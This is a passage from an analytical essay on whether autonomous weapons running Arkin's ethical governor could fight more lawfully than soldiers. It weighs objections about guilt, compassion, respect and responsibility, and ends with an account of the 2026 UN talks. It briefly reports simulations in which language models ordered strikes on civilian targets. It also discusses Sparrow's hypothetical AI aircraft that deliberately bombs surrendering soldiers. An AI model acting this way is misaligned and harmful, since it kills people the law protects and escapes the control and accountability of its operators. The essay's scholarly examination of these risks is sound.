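The adaptor also depends on the casualties being found. In the simulation, friendly troops were close enough to discover the dead. A drone operating alone would have to detect the bodies itself, perhaps under rubble, and any it missed would add nothing to its guilt value.

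Arkin's team calls the weights arbitrary placeholders that should not guide any real mission, and someone could raise the weight on civilian deaths in a minute, so it would be unfair to make too much of the 134. The team also argues that a robot "willing and able to throw down one's arms" after unexpected events is better than one with no such mechanism. They are surely right on that narrow point, because a robot that stops after two bad attacks is less dangerous to civilians than one that carries on to a third.

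### The thermostat objection

Sharkey objects to calling any of this guilt. He imagines a care home owner who saves money by turning down the heating, so that elderly residents get hypothermia. The authorities force the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, since the people who had it installed made the moral decision. Sharkey thinks the adaptor works in much the same way, cutting off the weapons when a number reaches a set level, as a thermostat cuts off the heat. He suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name.

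Sharkey borrows part of this argument from Drew McDermott, a professor of AI at Yale, who complained that researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. A programmer who labels a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether other people still thought it understood anything. Sharkey fears that lawmakers and generals who hear about guilty, compassionate robots will expect a technical fix for moral problems. He cites a 2012 Pentagon advisory report, which warned that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement.

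Arkin's later work gives this complaint some support. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) reuse the formula in a project on robots that play games with children or help older people sort their pills. They replace "Guilt" with "Empathy" on the left-hand side and keep a(β − θ) on the right. The inputs differ, and the robot uses the result differently. But because the same expression can stand for either emotion, the label mostly reflects how the designer wants to use it.

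A machine might still have something that deserves to be called guilt. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robot guilt wouldn't have to hurt. The robot would need to represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and this would have to change which actions it treats as acceptable. The essay mentions Arkin's software as a rudimentary step in this direction, but the adaptor falls short of the essay's standard. After the first attack, the helicopter has smaller weapons, but it forecasts harm in the same way and makes the same kind of mistake again. Arkin's design includes a review after the mission that could add new prohibitions, but his team had not implemented it.

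None of this refutes Arkin's main claim. A mechanism that disables a robot's weapons can help it keep the laws of war, whether or not we call that mechanism guilt. It doesn't need to feel anything to do this, just as a thermostat can keep the residents of a care home warm without caring about them.

Sharkey's point is a stronger objection to the other half of the case, which praises robots for what they don't feel. He quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said that robots don't get hungry, aren't afraid and don't care if the guy next to them has just been shot. Sharkey replies that all of this is also true of a landmine and of his washing machine. The landmine is the better example because it feels no anger and still kills children, which shows that a lack of anger protects people only if something else in the machine limits what it does.

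Designers of newer systems may not even be able to count on a lack of anger. Language models learn from human writing, much of it angry or vengeful, and they can reproduce those patterns whether or not they feel anything. In Drinkall's simulated conflicts, models ordered strikes on civilian targets although they had no lives of their own to protect. The simulations don't show whether anything like anger lay behind those choices, but they count against the idea that a machine is calm and restrained by default.

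### Shots that soldiers decline

Pity, horror and reluctance to kill also affect what soldiers do, and premise 4 has to account for them. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that compassion can stop soldiers from killing civilians. It added that a dictator could use robots against his own people without worrying that his troops would turn on him.

Sparrow makes the worry more philosophical. He says that ethics is "a realm of meanings" and that the evil of murder makes sense only within a wider network of moral and emotional responses, which no set of rules can capture. This matters for Arkin's proposal when a person would see a reason to hold fire and the rules contain none. If the rules covered every case, a robot could do the right thing without understanding it.

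Arkin's team admits that some may see the lack of compassion as a serious deficit in a battlefield robot. They found few models of compassion that they could turn into software, and they hoped to add compassion later. But their main answer is that compassion is already "to a significant degree, legislated into" the laws of war. They contend that a robot that strictly obeys those laws therefore exhibits compassion for civilians, the wounded and others. Sharkey says this is like calling his refrigerator compassionate because it has never stopped his children from taking food.

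The refrigerator joke is also about the word. But the people in the robot's sights would care more about whether the rules would spare everyone whom compassion would spare, and in the well-known "naked soldier" cases the rules would not.

The poet Robert Graves was sniping in the First World War when he saw a German about 700 yards away taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the bather. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, had crept above the Austrian trenches and was aiming at a young officer when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu wanted one too. He felt it was his duty to fire, but he couldn't bring himself to kill a man alone like that. He asked his corporal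 whether he would do it, and the corporal also refused.

The law permitted all these shots, because the men were enemy soldiers and none of them was *hors de combat*.

Faced with Lussu's Austrian, a robot running Arkin's software would identify an enemy soldier inside the kill zone. No prohibition would apply, and an order to engage enemy soldiers would supply the obligation. Because there are no civilians nearby, the table would permit the attack at any level of military necessity, and the governor would let the robot fire. The adaptor would then count no friendly or noncombatant casualties and no damaged buildings, so guilt would stay at zero.

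So Arkin's reply fails in these cases, because the law requires less compassion than some soldiers show. He could try to add the missing compassion to the rules of engagement, perhaps with an order to capture or scare off any soldier who poses no immediate threat. Since a robot can take risks, it might carry out such an order more reliably than a frightened patrol would. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army in the American Civil War provides a precedent, as it forbade troops to fire on outposts, sentinels and pickets except to drive them in.

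An army would have to want such a rule, even though this kind of mercy has military disadvantages. At Anzio in the Second World War, the British soldier Raleigh Trevelyan saw a German wandering across his line of fire at sunrise and told his companion just to scare the man away. A sergeant complained that the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were, and he may have been right. A soldier can make an exception without asking his army to adopt it as policy, but Arkin's robot can make only exceptions that somebody has approved in advance.

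A few anecdotes, most of them from gifted writers, can easily be given too much weight. They are about enemy soldiers, whereas Arkin's chief concern is civilians. Graves's scruple didn't save the man in the bath. And declining a lawful shot doesn't change a tally of violations, so a robot could kill every one of these men and still have no violations.

### Marshall's fifteen percent

A famous statistic seems to show that such reluctance is very common. Arkin cites a 1947 book by S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist and Army historian, which reported that only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. He presents this under the heading "Human Failings in the Battlefield", as evidence that soldiers lacked an "offensive spirit". He adds that half of the F-86 pilots in one study of the Korean War never fired their guns.

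Not firing is a failing in an army trying to win a battle, but a soldier who doesn't fire doesn't kill anyone, and premise 4 is about restraints on killing. If Marshall was right, and if conscience was the reason soldiers didn't fire, then a robot that always fires when its orders require it would remove a very large restraint.

Marshall was probably wrong about how few soldiers fired their weapons. According to History News Network, he first wrote that no more than a quarter of the men would fire, then later lowered this to 15%. The military historian Roger Spiller found no record in Marshall's notes that he ever asked soldiers whether they had fired, according to HistoryNet. For *S. L. A. Marshall’s Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, a former lieutenant who escorted Marshall to several group interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered firing coming up only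 incidentally, while Marshall jotted down a few cryptic notes. Brennan had also led a rifle platoon, and his men fired "pretty consistently" when told to. Chambers concludes that Marshall's figure was probably a guess.

So critics of Arkin can't rely on the figure either. Even if it were sound, the motive would be unclear, because a man who keeps his head down under fire may simply be afraid of getting shot.

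Chambers writes that Marshall's claims contributed to changes in infantry training designed to make more soldiers fire. Armies already try to wear down their own troops' reluctance to fire, which slightly weakens the contrast between robots and soldiers. But a robot without that reluctance needs no such training, which may not work on every soldier or on every day.

To show that premise 4 is true, Arkin would have to compare the harm that fear and anger cause with the harm that pity and reluctance prevent. MHAT IV gives a rough idea of part of the harm caused, since angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. Nobody has a comparable figure for the harm prevented, because the Army can ask soldiers whether they kicked a noncombatant much more easily than it can count the people who are alive because someone didn't shoot.

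The balance probably differs from one mission to another. A sailor hunting a submarine never sees the crew, so he feels little pity that a machine would lack, and perhaps little rage. A soldier searching a house sees the family's faces and may have lost a friend that morning, so both emotions are strong. Premise 4 is most doubtful in the kind of situation where Arkin most wants to remove anger.

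## Objections that remain if robots break the law less often

Premise 5 is that the fighter that breaks the law less often is more ethical, so using it is right. To test this premise, suppose the other four are true and an army has a robot that breaks the laws of war half as often as its soldiers do.

Arkin thinks there could be a duty to use a robot that spared civilians, and he compares it to the duty to use guided bombs. In 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, Human Rights Watch argued that there was a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities. An army that has guided bombs but drops unguided ones on a city kills people it could have spared. Arkin finds it contradictory that Human Rights Watch wants to ban robots before anyone has researched whether they would spare civilians.

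Arkin's critics can accept guided bombs and object to autonomous robots without quite contradicting themselves, because a person still chooses the building that a guided bomb hits. But if they would rather have soldiers choose the targets, they have to explain why that is worth the extra civilian deaths.

### Two deaths or three

Sparrow replies that Arkin uses the wrong standard. Someone who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't justify it by pointing out that others kill three. We expect soldiers to obey the law perfectly, even though they seldom do, because they are able and free to do so. Nobody can reasonably expect this of a robot that is certain to make some unlawful attacks. Sparrow concludes that sending the robot is defensible only if the number of civilian casualties is all that matters, which is a controversial view in the ethics of war.

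This is a good reply to a soldier making excuses, but a commander deciding whom to send is in a different position. Suppose she knows from experience that one of her two platoons kills two civilians for every ten combatants and the other kills three. If she has to send one, she should send the first. She can think this without believing that only totals matter, and she can still demand that the platoon kill no civilians. Any general who sends 10,000 soldiers to war can also be nearly certain that a few will commit crimes. Sparrow could answer that the general can at least demand that none do, whereas it makes no sense to demand anything of a robot. That's a real difference, but it's hard to see why civilians should face a higher risk of death because of it.

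Arkin therefore needs to claim only that an army should choose, among the permissible ways to fight, the one that harms the fewest civilians. Sparrow's better point is that some ways of fighting are never permissible. He told the journal Ethics & International Affairs in 2016 that we should refuse to firebomb an enemy kindergarten even if the shock would end the war early and save lives overall, and complained that "consequentialism plus science fiction quickly leads you to anywhere you want to go". Most people will agree with him about the kindergarten. To use this against Arkin, he has to show that sending a robot to kill is also wrong in itself, however many lives it saves.

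A simpler problem is that premise 5 concerns how often a fighter breaks the law, not how many people suffer. Sparrow argues that robots make war more likely because they let a government use force without risking its own troops. If robots halved violations per operation but the army launched three times as many operations, total violations would rise by 50%, and more civilians could die. Arkin lists this among the objections to his proposal and says he answers it elsewhere. The objection also applies to remotely piloted drones, so it isn't specific to autonomous weapons.

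### Would civilians agree to it?

Another defense of these weapons is that civilians in a future war zone might prefer robots to soldiers because robots would be less destructive. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams, who argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on al-Qaeda militants to Pakistani army operations because the army was much more destructive. Such a preference would help Arkin's case, because consent can make it acceptable to impose a risk that would otherwise wrong someone.

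Sparrow calls the argument that civilians would choose the less dangerous robots a red herring. The civilians may have done nothing to bring about the war, and the attacking army in effect tells them to accept the risk from its robots or face a greater risk from its troops. Choosing the robots may be rational, but he thinks the civilians' consent is in many ways coerced. He says any force the argument has comes from the lives saved.

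He is right that the civilians' preference for the safer weapon isn't proper consent. A man at gunpoint who would rather lose his watch than his wallet hasn't agreed to be robbed. But a robber who ignores that preference and takes the wallet has treated him even worse. If an army is going to attack anyway, the civilians' preference is a reason to use the safer weapon, but it doesn't justify the attack.

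### Killing someone as a person

Sparrow's main argument that robots are wrong in themselves comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 work on the moral basis of the rules of war. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even killing him, must be "aimed at him as a subject", and that he should be able to recognize himself as its object. A soldier who shoots at a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing, and the gunner could understand why. If the soldier shells the gunner's village to break the gunner's spirit, he is using the villagers to get at him.

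On this view, applying the principle of distinction is partly a way of acknowledging another person's humanity. A soldier who asks whether the person in front of him is a civilian allows that this person may have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow argues that this relationship is missing when a robot selects the target. In some sense, nobody has decided that this person should die. The objection would apply even to a robot that never misidentified anyone.

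Sparrow then raises a serious difficulty for his own argument. It treats the robot as the killer, but a robot that isn't a moral agent might just be a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the victim and the officer who launched it. The officer doesn't know exactly whom the robot will kill. But an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away probably doesn't know who is there either, and a landmine kills whoever happens to step on it. If respect is possible with those weapons, it's hard to see why it would be impossible with a robot. (Sparrow adds that the comparison could instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.)

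Arkin has to treat the robot as a tool too, since he says it has no moral agency. Sparrow thinks this fits badly with supporters' praise for robots' ability to make complex decisions by themselves. The more a robot decides, the harder it is to believe that it simply carries out the commander's intention. This creates some tension, but not enough to defeat Arkin's case, since a chess program makes better moves than the person who switched it on and nobody thinks it has moral agency.

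### What sending a robot expresses

Sparrow's fallback argument, which applies even if the robot is a tool, is based on what an army expresses about its enemies when it sends a machine to kill them.

Sparrow's test case is the mutilation of corpses. It causes the dead no suffering, yet people widely regard it as a war crime because, he says, it expresses a profound disrespect for their humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention and can change over time, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental. He thinks killing by robot is similar. He says most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats the victim like vermin. If that is what the act means in our society, then a commander who sends the robot does have a relationship with the victim, but a disrespectful one.

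Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case against these weapons "(much) weaker" than critics might like. He told Ethics & International Affairs that people could get used to killer robots, in which case sending one might stop being disrespectful. This is one reason he wants to strengthen the existing attitude against them now. He points out that people once accepted some of the weapons they now consider evil in themselves.

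Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, doubts that the convention is as strong as Sparrow thinks. In the 2013 American survey that Sparrow relies on, 39% strongly opposed these weapons and 16% somewhat opposed them, but nobody asked them why. A 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch found 61% opposed, and about two thirds of those said the weapons would cross a moral line. That is roughly 40% of all respondents, a large minority but not enough to make a settled convention.

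Dean then grants the convention for the sake of argument and asks how much it should count. Suppose an enemy believes that copper contaminates the soul and asks not to be shot with copper bullets. If other bullets work as well, we have a reason to use them, even if we think the belief is superstitious. But if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, that benefit outweighs the reason to avoid them. Dean concludes that respect for conventions gives us a real but fairly weak reason not to use autonomous weapons, and that saving lives may well outweigh it.

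This seems right, and the example of the corpse supports it. Mutilating a dead soldier doesn't save anyone, so the example shows only that disrespect is wrong when it serves no important purpose. Arkin's robot would save civilians' lives. Many people would find it disrespectful to cut open a body against the family's wishes, but would allow it if it were the only way to stop an epidemic.

### Who answers for the deaths

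Sparrow's older objection, in *Killer Robots* (2007), is about blame. He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The attack is deliberate, not a targeting error. Perhaps the AI decided that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or perhaps it wanted revenge for other robots. This would be a war crime if a human pilot did it, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when the pilot is a machine.

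Robert Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible, and rejects all three. The more autonomous the machine is, the less its actions come from the people who built it or sent it, so the less fair it is to blame them. But it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine itself responsible. Other writers call this absence of anyone to blame a "responsibility gap".

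The gap matters to Sparrow because he thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. We owe this to our enemies as a minimal form of respect, and their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, but he objects to a weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

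Arkin designed the responsibility advisor to prevent this by having named people accept responsibility for a mission before it begins and for any override. In the simulated convoy attack that endangered a taxi, there would be a record of who had authorized the mission. Arkin, who titled a 2013 position paper *The Robot Didn't Do it*, believes a human must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon. Those responsible could include scientists, manufacturers and policymakers as well as commanders and soldiers.

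A name on a form identifies who has to answer for the deaths, but it doesn't show that blaming this person is fair, since he authorized the mission before anyone had seen the taxi. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, defend this kind of arrangement as an exchange in which someone takes a prestigious office and agrees in advance to answer for what the machine does, even if nothing else connects him to it. Similarly, a ship's captain may have to answer for a collision that happened while he was asleep. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle the question of responsibility.

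The vengeful aircraft in Sparrow's example is also the kind of machine Arkin hopes to avoid building, and Arkin's governor is supposed to block attacks on soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow later conceded that his argument probably depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the one in his 2016 article, and that some of the weapons then in early development would have no agency.

Blame for unlawful killings becomes harder to assign as the robots get better. A commander who sends out a robot that often bombs prisoners is reckless, and we can blame her for the deaths. But she has done nothing reckless if she sends the best robot available, which makes half as many unlawful attacks as her soldiers would. If that robot kills a prisoner, there may be no one who deserves blame, whereas a soldier who shoots a prisoner is usually to blame himself.

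An army that switched to such robots could therefore commit fewer unlawful killings, but a larger share of them would have no culprit. That would be a loss to the families. But if soldiers would unlawfully kill ten people and robots five, the five people spared would presumably rather be alive than have someone to blame for their deaths. An army could also compensate the families, explain what happened and withdraw the robot without finding a guilty person. The responsibility advisor would help with this if the army were willing to publish what the advisor recorded.

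### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that no set of rules can capture moral reasoning, and that even a robot which always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. The second objection matters more here because it applies however well a robot performs.

One of their examples is a racist soldier who joins the army because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill its members, but who attacks only lawful targets. Most of us would still be uneasy about sending him to fight, and more uneasy about an army that recruited such men as a matter of policy. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier, who is closer to the robot because he isn't moved by moral reasons at all.

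*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to both Sparrow and these three philosophers, argues that their picture of the robot is incoherent because it has the robot making genuine decisions without being responsible for them. According to the paper, if the robot is a genuine agent, it can be responsible for what it does and may also have rights or interests of its own. Otherwise, it is a kind of social institution in physical form, and its behavior is the product of many people's choices.

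Arkin's robot clearly belongs with the institutions. Lawyers and officers wrote its rules, programmers coded them, and a commander sent it out. We can ask whether those people had good reasons, just as we can ask why a town installed a traffic light without asking about the light's reasons. The racist soldier bothers us because his reasons are bad, and we may also worry about what he will do when nobody is watching. A robot without reasons of its own has no hatred to act on. The sociopath is a better comparison, but much of our unease about him probably also comes from what he might do next, and we have assumed that the robot behaves better than a normal soldier.

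The choice may be too simple for a machine that learns its behavior and surprises its makers. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe their objection as a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh, for example if the robots made far fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers. Premise 5 can survive such an objection if the robots' advantage is large enough.

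### A moratorium, a ban or more talks

Arkin thought the question was about performance, so he supported a moratorium on deploying these weapons until they met international standards. In an essay from about 2013, he called a ban premature. A United Nations expert on unlawful killings had recommended something similar to Arkin's moratorium that year. Arkin wasn't opposed to a ban if international society wanted one, but he doubted that anyone could enforce it, citing Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow. He thought existing law was probably adequate, since it already forbids weapons that can't distinguish civilians from combatants.

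Sharkey and Sparrow want a prohibition. Sharkey's objections about recognition and proportionality would lose much of their force if robots outperformed soldiers, so on those points he and Arkin disagree mostly about what machines will be able to do. Sparrow says that good test results would not answer his argument about respect, because he objects to using the robots at all, whatever the effects. A moratorium would not suit him, because he doesn't think the evidence could settle the question.

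Governments have adopted neither policy. In 2013 Arkin described a recent Pentagon directive as close to a moratorium on certain kinds of lethal robot. American policy has since moved the other way. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the US government vowed in its 2025 National Security Strategy that America would dominate autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon called in a January 2026 memo for removing bureaucratic barriers to military AI. In the memo, the Pentagon envisages AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps that lead to a strike.

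The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Before a week-long conference in Geneva in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the text was weakened because large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, opposed it.

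The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely.
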